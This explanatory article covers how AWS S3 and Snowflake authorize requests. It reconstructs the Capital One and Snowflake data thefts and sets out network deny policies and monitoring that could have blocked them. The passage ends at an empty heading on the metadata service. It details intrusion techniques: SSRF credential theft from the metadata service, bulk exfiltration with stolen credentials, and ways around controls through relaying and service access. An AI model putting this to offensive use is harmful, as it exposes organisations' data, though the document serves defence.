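# Cloud network restrictions and monitoring that could have blocked the Capital One and Snowflake data thefts

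## How cloud storage decides whether to answer a request

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied data on about 100 million American and six million Canadian customers of the bank Capital One, as Finextra's *Appeals court rules Capital One hacker's sentence was too light* recounts. The bank kept the data in storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Between February and October 2024 Connor Riley Moucka and others used stolen logins to copy data from more than 165 organizations that kept databases with Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data for its customers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported Moucka's guilty plea, which also covered the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. In both cases the thieves held working credentials, and the storage service answered their requests as it would those of any caller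 with working credentials. AWS and Snowflake already offered some controls that check where a request comes from or raise an alert when requests look wrong, and they have since added others. The question is whether those controls would have refused the thieves' requests, flagged them, or let them through unnoticed.

### Reachable from anywhere

Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service) is a service for storing files. A customer creates a bucket, a named container, and puts files in it. Software reads a file by sending a web request to an Amazon address, and S3 returns either the file or an error. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon S3* describes S3's interfaces as "callable from any network location". Unless the customer has opened the bucket to the public, the caller must sign each request with valid credentials. By default, S3 checks only this signature, not the caller's location.

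A request from a stranger's laptop to a company's AWS storage bucket never crosses the company's firewall, though people who have run their own data centers tend to expect it to. A company can set up a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network for its servers and databases, and put a firewall at the edge. But Packet Mischief's *IAM Is the Perimeter* (2023), a blog post by a network engineer, shows that firewalls and AWS's other traffic filters always belong to a VPC, while the interfaces for creating a bucket or deleting a file sit in public address space outside every customer's VPC. AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), therefore has to do the firewall's job for buckets. The firewall still matters for the servers behind it, which hold credentials.

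Snowflake starts from much the same default. According to Snowflake's *Controlling network traffic with network policies*, users can connect from any computer or device until an administrator creates and activates a network policy, which is a list of permitted or blocked network locations. According to Snowflake's *Malicious IP Protection*, the company now automatically blocks addresses it rates as high-risk, drawn from a list of suspect addresses compiled from outside threat-intelligence data. The list covers anonymous VPNs and proxies, exit points of the Tor anonymity network, and addresses with a record of malicious behavior such as automated password guessing. A thief using an address not yet on the list can still try a stolen password.

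### One request, from server to bucket

A server that a bank runs inside its VPC to process loan applications might need to read a scanned form from a bucket.

The server first needs permission, so an administrator assigns it a role that they have created. A role is a set of permissions that a server or a person can take on. The server's software then requests temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service at an internal address (169.254.169.254), so no password is stored on the disk. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows a sample reply containing an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS rotates the credentials automatically and makes a new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires.

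The credentials' short life limits the damage from a leak, but by default they are not tied to the server. The same page explains how to use them from another machine, for instance to test a policy, by supplying the access key, the secret key and the session token. Anyone who copies those three strings can do the same until they expire, and can get a new set if the leak is still open. AWS also warns about programs on the server that make web requests on someone else's behalf, such as HTTP proxies. An outsider who can control where such a program sends its requests may be able to send one to the metadata service and read the reply.

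The loan server signs its request and sends it to S3. AWS's *Gateway endpoints* describes two routes. On one, the request leaves the VPC through an internet gateway and goes to S3's public address, although the traffic stays on Amazon's own network. The other runs through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from the VPC to an AWS service. The free kind for S3, called a gateway endpoint, adds an entry to the VPC's routing table, and servers on that table then use the endpoint automatically. The bank can attach an endpoint policy to limit what passes through, but the default policy allows everything, according to AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3*. Requests sent through the endpoint reach S3 with a private source address instead of a public one, along with the identity of the endpoint and the VPC. A policy can test these facts, which AWS calls condition keys.

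The endpoint gives the bank's own servers a private path to storage, but it leaves the public address open. Packet Mischief stresses that nothing changes for anyone outside the VPC. If a thief sends the same request with the same credentials from a laptop, it goes straight to the public address and bypasses the VPC, the firewall and the endpoint policy. Only the policies that AWS evaluates for every request, whatever its route, can still stop it.

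### How AWS combines policies

When a request arrives, AWS authenticates the caller, gathers the facts about the request and works out which policies apply, in the sequence that AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* sets out. Several kinds of policy can bear on a single file read, and they differ mainly in whom they bind:

- An identity policy belongs to one user or role and grants or denies it actions.
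- A bucket policy belongs to one bucket and applies to anyone who tries to use it.
- An endpoint policy applies only to requests that pass through that VPC endpoint.
- A service control policy (SCP) limits what an organization's own users and roles may do, across all its AWS accounts.
- A resource control policy (RCP) limits how anyone, insider or outsider, may use the organization's buckets and certain other resources.

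Identity and bucket policies can grant access. The two organization-wide kinds can only narrow what other policies have granted. For a caller and a bucket in the same account, AWS (2025) gives the order of evaluation:

1. AWS searches all the applicable policies for a deny that matches the request. A single match ends the matter, and AWS refuses.
2. The RCPs must allow the request. AWS attaches an allow-everything RCP that customers cannot remove, so in practice RCPs restrict access only through their denies.
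3. The SCPs must allow it.
4. Either the bucket policy or the identity policy must allow it.
5. If the role has a permissions boundary (a cap on that role) or the session has its own policy (a cap on that session), those must allow it as well. Bucket policies that name a user or a session directly can escape these last caps, though never an explicit deny.

Leaving the caps aside, and adding the endpoint policy where the request uses an endpoint, the test comes down to this:

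allowed = (no deny matches) AND (RCPs allow) AND (SCPs allow) AND (endpoint policy allows) AND (identity policy allows OR bucket policy allows)

AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* explains that a caller from a different account than the bucket's needs permission from both accounts. If either check fails, S3 returns error 403, "Access Denied".

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of a user named Carlos. His identity policy allows full access to the bucket that shares his user name and denies access to any bucket with "log" in its name. When he tries to save a file to a bucket whose name ends in "-logs", AWS refuses because the deny applies. He can save to his own bucket because no deny applies and his identity policy and the bucket policy both allow the request, although either one's permission would have been enough.

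Suppose the bank writes a bucket policy that allows the loan server's role to read files if the request comes from the bank's VPC. This restricts nothing, because the role's identity policy already allows it to read the files from anywhere, and one allow is enough. A thief with the role's credentials could still read them from outside the VPC. To prevent this, the bank has to deny every read that doesn't come from the VPC. AWS uses this form in its sample policies, and cautions that such a deny also locks out staff who open the bucket through AWS's web console.

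According to AWS's guide to access management, "an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allows", so a central security team can write one deny that holds regardless of the permissions individual teams have granted. In Snowflake, a block overrides an allow only within a single network policy. When several policies apply, Snowflake uses the most specific one, so a policy on one user replaces the account-wide policy for that user, even if it is less strict.

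### The data perimeter

AWS calls a set of such organization-wide rules a data perimeter. An overview on its security blog defines this as preventive controls that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. Trusted identities are the organization's own users and roles, trusted resources are the buckets and other things its accounts own, and expected networks are its VPCs and data centers. All three categories also cover AWS services working on the customer's behalf, because they often need access too. For example, CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, has to write its records into the customer's bucket from a network that Amazon owns.

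AWS's *Perimeter overview* expresses the goal as an implication:

access inside the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity AND trusted resource AND expected network

A request that meets all three conditions still needs an ordinary policy that allows it, and a role with far too many permissions still has them inside the perimeter. An organization has to enforce each condition from two sides, so each one yields two objectives. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* pairs each objective with a policy type. The last column of the table adds an example of a request that enforcing each objective would block.

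| Part | Objective | Policy type | Example of a refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | Only trusted identities can access the organization's resources | RCP | A stranger's AWS account reads a bucket that an employee shared too widely |
| Identities | Only trusted identities can make requests from its networks | VPC endpoint policy | An intruder on a company server uses credentials from the intruder's own AWS account |
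| Resources | Its identities can access only trusted resources | SCP | An employee's role copies files into a personal bucket |
| Resources | Only trusted resources are accessible from its networks | VPC endpoint policy | A program on a company server uploads files to an outside bucket |
| Networks | Its identities can access resources only from expected networks | SCP | Someone uses a company role's credentials from a café |
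| Networks | Its resources are accessible only from expected networks | RCP | Anyone, with any credentials, reads a company bucket from a home connection |

Only the last two rows of the table can block a thief who uses a stolen credential to read the bucket directly from outside the company's network. The role and the bucket both belong to the organization, so the request passes the identity and resource checks. AWS describes this danger in its guidance on network perimeters, using the example of a developer who mistakenly emails credentials taken from a company server. The resource rows apply if the thief tries to move files from inside the company's network to a bucket elsewhere.

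Capital One could not have used the table as it stands, because AWS introduced RCPs only in November 2024. Before that, a customer had to put the equivalent deny statement into each bucket's policy. The table also does not apply to Snowflake, where a customer's users log in to Snowflake's service and not to the customer's own AWS account. Snowflake's closest equivalent to the last row is the network policy.

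### Refusing a request and flagging it

Every control in the table is preventive. AWS evaluates the policies before S3 releases any data, so a refused caller gets only an error message. A detective control works after the event. Software searches the logs for suspicious patterns and raises an alert, which a person or another program must then act on.

In its whitepaper on data perimeters, AWS (2025) treats detection as the fallback where prevention is impractical. Some AWS services let a customer send a continuous copy of its logs to another account, and no condition key can distinguish a legitimate destination from a hostile one. Banning the feature may be too blunt, so AWS suggests a program that runs whenever someone sets up such a feed and deletes the feed if its destination is outside the organization. This works fairly well for a feed, since deleting it stops the flow before much data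 has leaked, but much less well for a file that a thief has already downloaded and that can't be retrieved. An alert about bulk copying is useful only if someone acts on it before most of the data has been taken.

Prevention has a different weakness. Whoever writes a network rule must know in advance every place that legitimate requests come from, including partners' networks and the AWS services that act for the company. If the writer forgets one, the rule blocks its requests and causes an outage. Incomplete knowledge is less disruptive in detection, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time but does not halt the business.

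Network restrictions and monitoring also support each other. When Snowflake blocks an address on its high-risk list, it records the failed attempt in the customer's login history. A blocked attempt under a real employee's name may be the earliest sign of a leaked password, provided someone reads the log.

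## Reconstructing the two thefts request by request

A network rule tests facts about a request, so how well one would have worked depends on which credential the thief held, which network the request came from and which system answered it. Each theft relied on three kinds of request, each sent repeatedly but numbered only once here. Requests 1 to 3 are Thompson's against Capital One, and requests 4 to 6 are from the group that stole data from Snowflake's customers.

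### Capital One, March and April 2019

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019) is the most detailed public account. Joel Martini, the FBI agent in charge of the case, drew largely on Capital One's own logs. On July 17, 2019, a stranger e-mailed the bank about a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file's web address included Thompson's full name. The file was timestamped April 21 and contained the network address of a Capital One server, three commands and a list of more than 700 buckets. The bank tried the commands and they worked, so the hole was still open almost four months after Thompson first copied data through it.

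Capital One had misconfigured a web application firewall (WAF), a program that filters what visitors send to a website. According to Martini, the mistake let commands from outside reach a server and run there. Request 1, the first of the three commands, obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". Thompson needed no password because the server passed her request to the metadata service, which in March 2019 answered requests from any program on the server.

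Thompson used a script that scanned millions of public AWS addresses for weak spots, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), the appeals court's majority opinion and dissent on her sentence. She had not singled out Capital One. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and copied data from at least 30. She ran the copying command only where the credentials permitted it, so at some of the organizations whose data she did not copy, a role with few permissions may have been enough to stop her without any network rule.

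Request 2 listed the bank's buckets. On March 22 Thompson used the WAF-Role to run the listing command several times, from addresses that Martini believed to be Tor exit points. The role did not normally list buckets. The list of more than 700 names in the GitHub file dates from April 21, when she ran the command from an address belonging to IPredator, a VPN provider with servers in Sweden. Since temporary credentials expire, she must have repeated request 1 between the two dates.

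A listing returns only bucket names, but Thompson could use them to choose what to copy. AWS authorizes such a request based on the role's own permissions and any organization-wide limits. Bucket policies don't apply because the request does not name a bucket, so Thompson would still have received the list if the bank had restricted all 700 of its buckets with such policies.

Request 3 copied the files with the "sync" command, which compares a bucket with a folder on the caller's machine and downloads whatever the folder lacks. One sync command sends many separate read requests, at least one per file, and S3 allows or denies each one. Thompson could copy only from the buckets that the role had permission to read, which were some but not all of the 700. She ran sync repeatedly on March 22. Martini traced several of these runs to another IPredator address and gave no address for the rest. A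 class-action pleading, *Re Amended Application for Authorization*, dates the theft to March 22 and 23. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the files went to a server in her home.

One of the files held credit application data in a compressed table format. Capital One told Martini that the WAF-Role had opened this file on March 22 and at no other time between January 1 and July 20. The bank must therefore have kept logs of individual file reads, which not every AWS customer does. It already had evidence of request 3 in its logs when an outsider's e-mail alerted it to the theft.

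Krebs on Security (2019) put the data stolen from Capital One at nearly 30 gigabytes. The much larger figures in press reports cover all of Thompson's victims. The Record gives the prosecutors' count as more than 20 terabytes from more than 30 companies, and CyberScoop's *Accused Capital One hacker had as much as 30 terabytes of stolen* reports that investigators held between 20 and 30 terabytes. In the court documents on Capital One, Forrest and Sung count 98 million Americans, and Martini counts about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The Social Security count is far smaller than the number of people because the bank had replaced most Social Security numbers with stand-in values before storing them.

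The amount of data stolen matters for any control that works by volume or speed. At 100 megabits per second, Capital One's 30 gigabytes would take 40 minutes to download, while 20 terabytes would take more than 18 days. Thompson's connections through Tor and a VPN were probably slower, but even at a tenth of that speed she could have downloaded Capital One's data in under seven hours. Anyone who mistakes the 20-terabyte figure for Capital One's share will badly overestimate how long the bank had to react.

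Request 3 passed AWS's permission checks because its signature was valid, the role had permission to read the files and no deny rule matched. Thompson's lawyers made much the same point in her defense, arguing that the servers had authorized her by automatically giving her the credentials. Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the charges on that ground in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022). He held that only a computer's owner or a similar authority can give authorization, and that being technically able to get in is not the same thing. In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. S3 can only check the conditions that the bucket's owner has set, so it cannot determine whether someone with valid credentials is authorized in the judge's sense. The source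 network is one of the few facts about a request that can differ between a thief and the rightful holder of the same credentials.

### Two readings of the route to S3

Martini's complaint does not identify the network from which requests 2 and 3 reached S3, and several conclusions about the controls depend on which network it was.

- **Reading A:** Thompson took the credentials to her own computer and sent the listing and copying requests through Tor or the VPN straight to S3's public address. They arrived from an address that had nothing to do with the bank.
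- **Reading B:** Thompson sent the listing and copying requests to Capital One's misconfigured server, as she had with request 1, and the server relayed them. They arrived at S3 from the bank's own network.

A rule that refuses requests from outside the bank's networks would have stopped her under reading A but not under reading B. Under reading B, her requests would even have carried the identity of the bank's VPC if the bank had routed that server's traffic through a VPC endpoint.

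The complaint's wording supports both readings. Martini describes single commands as "executed from" Tor and IPredator addresses, which fits reading A. But he introduces the same log entries as connections to Capital One's server, which the bank attributed to one person because of "similar unusual communications through the misconfigured firewall", and this fits reading B.

Capital One's server could probably have relayed the requests to S3. *Clouded Judgment*, a magazine feature on the trial (Cassidy, 2023), describes a handwritten note that a senior AWS security engineer received at a company gathering in Seattle in May 2019. The note gave a network address, which was Capital One's, called it an "Open Socks Proxy" and said it could "hit IMS", apparently the metadata service. A SOCKS proxy is a server that passes on almost any internet traffic a caller gives it, including encrypted requests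 to S3. A server that could only fetch web pages for outsiders would have been enough for request 1, but hardly for a bulk copy with Amazon's own tools. Nobody established who wrote the note. The defense suggested that it may have been Thompson, which Lasnik called "an unproven fact". The note also doesn't show how Thompson used the server.

More of the evidence favors reading A. Forrest and Sung write that she saved the credentials on her computer, which let her "authenticate directly" into customers' cloud environments, where she then ran sync. This is the appeals court's summary after a full trial, so it carries more weight than the charges, but the appeal was about the length of her sentence, and the judges had no reason to be exact about network routes. Prosecutors describe the same sequence in the indictment, with commands sent to the misconfigured servers to get the credentials and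 then, as separate steps, the use of those credentials to list and copy data.

Thompson gave her own account of the route in June 2019. When someone in a chat group told her not to go to jail, she replied that she was "ipredator > tor > s3" on all of it. Martini took this as a description of her method, and the chain includes no victim's server. But her message was a boast in a chat, and it doesn't quite match the logs. If Tor had always been the last stop before S3, the logs would not show IPredator addresses as the source of any command.

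The logs also offer some evidence for reading A. Martini's entries for March 22 and April 21 combine the role, the command and an outside address. Under reading A, AWS's request logs would have contained all three. Under reading B, those logs would have contained the address of Capital One's server instead of the outside address. The server's own log would have contained the outside address, but probably not the role or the command, because Amazon's tools normally encrypt what they send to S3. This is not proof, because Capital One could have matched the two sets of logs by their timestamps.

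Thompson also had little reason to relay anything through the bank's server. The credentials worked from any network, and relaying would have made a large download slower and more conspicuous in the server's traffic. Reading A is therefore more likely, but no published trial evidence settles the question. Reading B is still worth testing against each control, even if she never did it. A thief who found the bucket closed to outside networks would have had a reason to try the relay, and the opening used for request 1 was still there.

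### Snowflake, 2024

The thieves who took data from Snowflake's customers used stolen credentials and did not need a server flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the campaign and named the group behind it UNC5537. Its report of June 10, 2024, *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, is the main source on the group's methods. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to stolen customer credentials and, as SecurityWeek reported, found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own corporate systems. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims.

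The evidence on the Snowflake thefts is less specific than the evidence on Capital One. Martini gave dates and addresses for single commands against one victim, while Mandiant described a pattern across many. The criminal charges cover only some of the campaign's reported victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Connor Riley Moucka and John Erin Binns* summarizes accusations that the two men schemed to break into at least 10 organizations' networks. Requests 4 to 6 therefore describe the typical case, and individual victims' cases may have differed.

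Request 4 was a login with a real user's name and password. Infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords from infected computers, had gathered them earlier. Malpedia, a catalog of malware and hacking groups, links six infostealers to the campaign in its entry *UNC5537*, including Lumma, RedLine and Vidar. The group did not have to infect anyone itself, since criminals trade such passwords. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) mentions buying them as one way the group got them.

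The accounts had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A correct password was therefore enough to open a Snowflake session unless the customer had set a network policy. Thompson's credentials came from a server and expired within hours, but a person's password works until somebody changes it, so a password stolen by malware could still open an account long after the malware was gone.

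In several of its investigations, Mandiant traced some of the stolen passwords to infected computers that contractors also used for personal activities, such as games and pirated software. The victim's security staff could not inspect such a machine and might not have known it existed. Contractors also tend to work for several clients, so one infected laptop can expose passwords to more than one company's data.

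Mandiant traced the group's logins to commercial VPN services and rented servers, and reported none from a network that the victim trusted. The contractor evidence does not change this, because it concerns where the malware stole the password, while a network policy checks where the password is later used. These can be the same place if a thief still controls a contractor's laptop and logs in through it. The request then comes from the contractor's connection, which the victim may well have allowed. This would be Snowflake's counterpart to reading B, in which a request is relayed through a machine that the victim accepts. Mandiant's account gives no sign that the group needed to do this.

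In request 5, the group queried the victim's tables and used Snowflake's COPY INTO command to save the results as compressed files in a temporary stage, a file area inside Snowflake that disappears when the session ends. Snowflake allowed this because the stolen account had permission to read the tables and create a stage. An analyst preparing a large export may send the same commands.

At this point the data had not yet left Snowflake. It had been copied from the victim's tables to another area of the same service, so a control that monitored only traffic leaving the network would have detected nothing. Request 6 took the files out using Snowflake's GET command, which downloads files from a stage to a folder on the user's own machine, in this case one the thieves had chosen. The session from request 4 also covered this request, so nobody had to enter the password again. Thompson's sync command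 had listed, read and downloaded the files in one step, whereas the Snowflake group's method left a defender at least a short interval after the files were prepared and before they were downloaded.

The group then demanded money from the victims and offered data for sale on criminal forums. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* puts the group's takings at more than $2 million.

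### The six requests

For requests 2 and 3 the network column gives the source address at S3 under each reading.

| Request | Credential | Network it came from | Action | System that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Tor or IPredator, relayed by Capital One's server | Fetch the WAF-Role's temporary credentials | The misconfigured firewall, then the metadata service |
| 2 | WAF-Role's temporary credentials | A: Tor on March 22, IPredator on April 21. B: Capital One's server | List the names of more than 700 buckets | AWS's permission system, from the role's own permissions |
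| 3 | WAF-Role's temporary credentials | A: IPredator for several of the copies, unstated for the rest. B: Capital One's server | Copy files, nearly 30 gigabytes in all | S3, for each file, from the policies on the role and the bucket |
| 4 | A user's name and stolen password, with no second factor | Commercial VPNs and rented servers | Log in to the victim's Snowflake account | Snowflake's login check |
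| 5 | The session opened by request 4 | As for request 4 | Write query results to a temporary stage | Snowflake, from the user's permissions |
| 6 | The session opened by request 4 | As for request 4 | Download the files from the stage | Snowflake, from the user's permissions |

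## Restricting the networks from which a bucket and a server's credentials can be used

Capital One could have set a network rule on the buckets Thompson copied from, or on the role whose credentials she used. It could also have tried to keep her from getting the credentials by protecting the metadata service. Some of the tools for these measures existed in March 2019, and AWS added others later.

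### A deny rule for the bucket

Suppose the bank's offices connect from the public addresses 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, written as 203.0.113.0/24 in policies. The servers that need the card applications are in one VPC and reach S3 through an endpoint. The bucket policy below blocks reads from anywhere else. It adapts an organization-wide sample in AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* to a single bucket.

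```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
    "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::card-applications",
                 "arn:aws:s3:::card-applications/*"],
    "Condition": {
      "NotIpAddressIfExists":    {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"},
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"},
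      "BoolIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false",
                       "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The lines above "Condition" apply the deny to everyone (the asterisk) who tries to read a file in this bucket or list its contents. The condition block then makes four tests, and the deny takes effect only if all four are true:

deny = (address is outside the office range) AND (VPC is not the bank's) AND (caller is not an AWS service) AND (no AWS service is acting for the caller)

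The first test is false for an employee in the office, and the second is false for a server in the VPC, so neither is refused. The last two tests cover requests from AWS's own services. According to AWS, aws:PrincipalIsAWSService is true when a service acts under its own identity, as CloudTrail does when it writes logs to a bucket. aws:ViaAWSService is true when a service acts with the caller's permissions, such as when an analyst runs a query in Athena, AWS's query tool, and Athena reads the files.

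A policy can test an S3 request's source VPC (aws:SourceVpc) only if the request came through a VPC endpoint, and its source IP address (aws:SourceIp) only if it did not. AWS Community's *Can We Use aws:SourceVpc Condition Without a VPC Endpoint?* explains that different parts of AWS add this information at different times. The service that issues temporary credentials can record how the user logged in, but not the network location, because the credentials haven't been used yet. AWS's public endpoint reads the source address from the request when it arrives, while a VPC endpoint adds the VPC as the request passes through.

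The rule therefore has to work when a key is missing. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* specifies that a test for a match is false if the key is missing, and a test for a mismatch is true. So a request with no source VPC counts as coming from the wrong VPC, which is what the bank wants. Adding "IfExists" to a test makes it true whenever the key is missing. The line about AWS services needs this suffix because anonymous requests have no aws:PrincipalIsAWSService key. Without the suffix, that test would be false and the deny would not apply to them. The suffix changes nothing in the two network lines, which are already mismatch tests.

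### Request 3 against the rule

The table covers one of Thompson's requests to copy data. Under reading A, she sent it from her own connection, and under reading B, the bank's server relayed it. Reading B has two columns because the server could have reached S3 by the public route or through an endpoint.

| Test | Reading A | Reading B, public route | Reading B, VPC endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address outside the permitted range | True (46.246.38.224) | False, if the bank permits the server's public address | True (key missing) |
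| VPC not the bank's | True (key missing) | True (key missing) | False |
| Caller not an AWS service | True | True | True |
| No AWS service acting for the caller | True | True | True |
| Result | Refused | Not refused | Not refused |

The address in the first column is the IPredator address to which Martini traced several of the copies. A Tor exit point's address would give the same result. The sync command would have failed before requesting any files, because it first lists the bucket's contents, and the rule also blocks listing.

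On the public route under reading B, aws:SourceIp is the server's own public address. The sample policy doesn't permit that address, but a bank whose server read the bucket this way would have had to add it for the server to work.

A narrower rule might have worked even then, because a firewall server has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If only servers in a different VPC used that bucket, the bank could have allowed requests only from that VPC, and S3 would have refused a request relayed through the firewall server. This depends on how Capital One had divided its servers among VPCs, which Martini does not describe.

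The effect of aws:SourceVpc also depends on where the endpoints are. In a test described on AWS Community, the key identified the endpoint's VPC, although its name suggests the VPC where the request started. The tester connected two VPCs, with a server in one and an endpoint in the other. A policy that named the server's VPC blocked the request, and one that named the endpoint's VPC allowed it. If a bank sends traffic from many VPCs through one shared endpoint, aws:SourceVpc is therefore the same for the firewall server as for the loan server.

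Both network keys existed in March 2019, so Capital One could have written the part of the rule that matters under reading A. AWS had not yet introduced the two keys for its own services, so the bank would have had to exempt the roles those services used one by one.

### Common mistakes in the bucket rule

Some mistakes lock out the bank's own staff. An administrator may write the two network tests as separate deny statements, one for addresses and one for VPCs. Because one matching deny is enough to refuse a request, the address statement blocks every server that uses the endpoint, and the VPC statement blocks every employee in the office. Another mistake is to put a private address range under aws:SourceIp, which works only with public addresses.

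Forgetting to exempt AWS's own services has similar effects. In an example from AWS, a company allows an encryption key to be used only from its own addresses. The service that runs the company's servers then can't decrypt the data key for an encrypted disk, because the service's request comes from Amazon's network. The exception keys were meant to solve such problems, but people easily confuse them. Security Boulevard (2021) quotes the cloud security researcher Scott Piper, who called having so many similar keys "chaos".

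The more dangerous mistakes leave the bucket open, and nobody notices because everything still works. If an administrator adds the "IfExists" suffix to an allow statement's check for the right VPC, a request from the public internet passes the check, because the request has no VPC key and the suffix makes a missing key count as a match. A wildcard in place of the VPC's identifier can match any VPC, including another customer's, so AWS warns that wildcards have no valid use in the VPC key.

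Even the correct rule has a gap in its last line. If the role has permission to use Athena, a thief with the role's credentials could connect to Athena from anywhere and have it read the bucket. The deny would not apply, because S3 would receive that request from an AWS service acting for the caller. To close the gap, the bank also needs a network rule on the role, so that AWS refuses the thief's request to Athena.

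A list of VPCs also goes out of date as teams create and delete them. AWS's post on scalable controls presents three newer keys that identify the endpoint's owner by AWS account, division of an organization or whole organization. With these keys, an administrator doesn't have to list each VPC, but not every AWS service supports them.

### Why the bucket rule doesn't cover request 2

The bucket rule doesn't apply to Request 2, because that request doesn't specify a bucket. According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, the s3:ListBucket permission in the sample policy is for listing the files inside one bucket. Thompson's command needed s3:ListAllMyBuckets instead.

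According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, that permission has no effect in a bucket policy, even if the policy names every S3 action. Another answer on the site, in *List contents of buckets*, says an administrator can't limit the permission to particular buckets, so a role can list either every bucket in the account or none.

The bank therefore had to deal with request 2 through the role. The simplest way was to withhold the permission to list buckets, which would have caused little disruption because the WAF-Role did not list buckets in its normal work. The sync command requires a bucket name, so Thompson would then have had to find the names elsewhere or guess them correctly. The bank could instead have put the network tests in the role's identity policy, in a deny statement covering every action. Under reading A, AWS would then have refused request 2 as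 well as request 3. Both measures were available in March 2019.

### Netflix's method for credentials

A network rule on the role has to specify where the role's servers are, which is difficult when a company constantly starts and stops servers. Netflix had this problem and published a way around it in 2018. William Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, describes a program that learns each server's address from CloudTrail, so that nobody has to keep an inventory. He wrote that checking against an inventory could take 30 minutes or more in a large environment. The program works in four steps:

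1. When a server starts with a role, AWS's server rental service, EC2, obtains credentials for it, and CloudTrail logs the event. The program creates a table row for that server and role.
2. The first time the log shows a request made with those credentials, the program saves the source address in the row.
3. It compares the address of every later request with the saved one and treats a different address as a sign of theft.
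4. It deletes the row after about six hours unless EC2 has renewed the credentials, which it does every one to six hours while the server is running.

This raises an alert but does not block any requests. Bengtson also wrote a companion post on prevention, and Curated SQL quotes its scope. The post covers two methods. One is to enforce where requests may originate by listing the permitted networks in a policy, as in the bucket rule. The other is to protect the metadata service.

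Under reading A, Netflix's program would probably have caught Thompson at request 2, when she used the WAF-Role from a Tor address. But if the firewall server had not yet made any requests, the program would have saved Thompson's address as the legitimate one and raised the alert only when the server first called AWS. To prevent this, Bengtson suggests having each server make one harmless logged request when it starts.

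The method doesn't work if the thief sends requests through the server. In Bengtson's example, which is close to reading B, a thief exploits a server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests of the outsider's choosing. The thief uses it first to fetch credentials from the metadata service and then to send signed requests to AWS. These requests come from the expected address. As a fallback, Bengtson proposes checking the user agent, a line of text in which the calling program identifies itself, because forged requests usually lack the text that Amazon's tools send. That check might not have exposed Thompson, who used Amazon's own tools, because an open SOCKS proxy would have passed on their user agent unchanged.

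According to the companion post, neither of its preventive methods stops a compromise if the attacker can run code on the server or has some other local presence there.

Capital One could have used either version in March 2019. The alerting program's usual problem is false alarms. A server that reaches some AWS services through an endpoint and others by the public route appears in the log under a private address and a public one, so the program has to accept both. False alarms also occur when someone attaches a new network interface or public address to a server, or when AWS makes requests on the server's behalf. The preventive version blocks legitimate servers when its list of networks is out of date.

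### Credentials that record where they belong

On March 6, 2023, AWS removed the need for such lists (*IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties*, 2023). Since then, all credentials that AWS issues to a server have included the identifier of the server's VPC and its main private address. The session token sent with each request contains these values, and policies can test them as `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc` and `aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4`.

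A policy can now compare where the credentials were issued with where a request came from. The sample rules in AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* amount to two denies:

deny if aws:SourceVpc ≠ aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc

deny if aws:VpcSourceIp ≠ aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4

The keys on the left describe the route of the request, and those on the right describe the credentials. The policy contains no VPC identifier or address, so the same policy works for every server a company owns. A further test limits the rule to credentials issued to servers, and another exempts requests that an AWS service makes on a server's behalf.

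If the rule applied to the role, requests 2 and 3 would both fail under reading A, because Thompson's requests would have had no source VPC and a missing key counts as a mismatch. Under reading B, a request relayed through the server and a VPC endpoint would pass both checks. If the server had no endpoint, AWS would refuse the relayed request, but also the server's legitimate requests.

The rule does block one kind of theft that the bucket policy allows. If a thief copies credentials from the firewall server and uses them on another of the bank's servers in the same VPC, the bucket policy allows the request because it comes from the right VPC. The second deny refuses it because the private address belongs to a different machine.

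These keys came four years too late for Capital One, which could only have written VPC identifiers or addresses into its policies by hand. Companies that use the keys have to provide a VPC endpoint for every AWS service their servers call, or exempt the services that lack one. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) warns that AWS will otherwise refuse those calls. Checking the private address without also checking the VPC is unsafe, because a thief could set up a server with the same private address in another network.

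On April 5, 2023, a month after publishing its own sample, AWS updated it to cover a case it had missed, so that servers could attach encrypted disks.

### The metadata service and request 1

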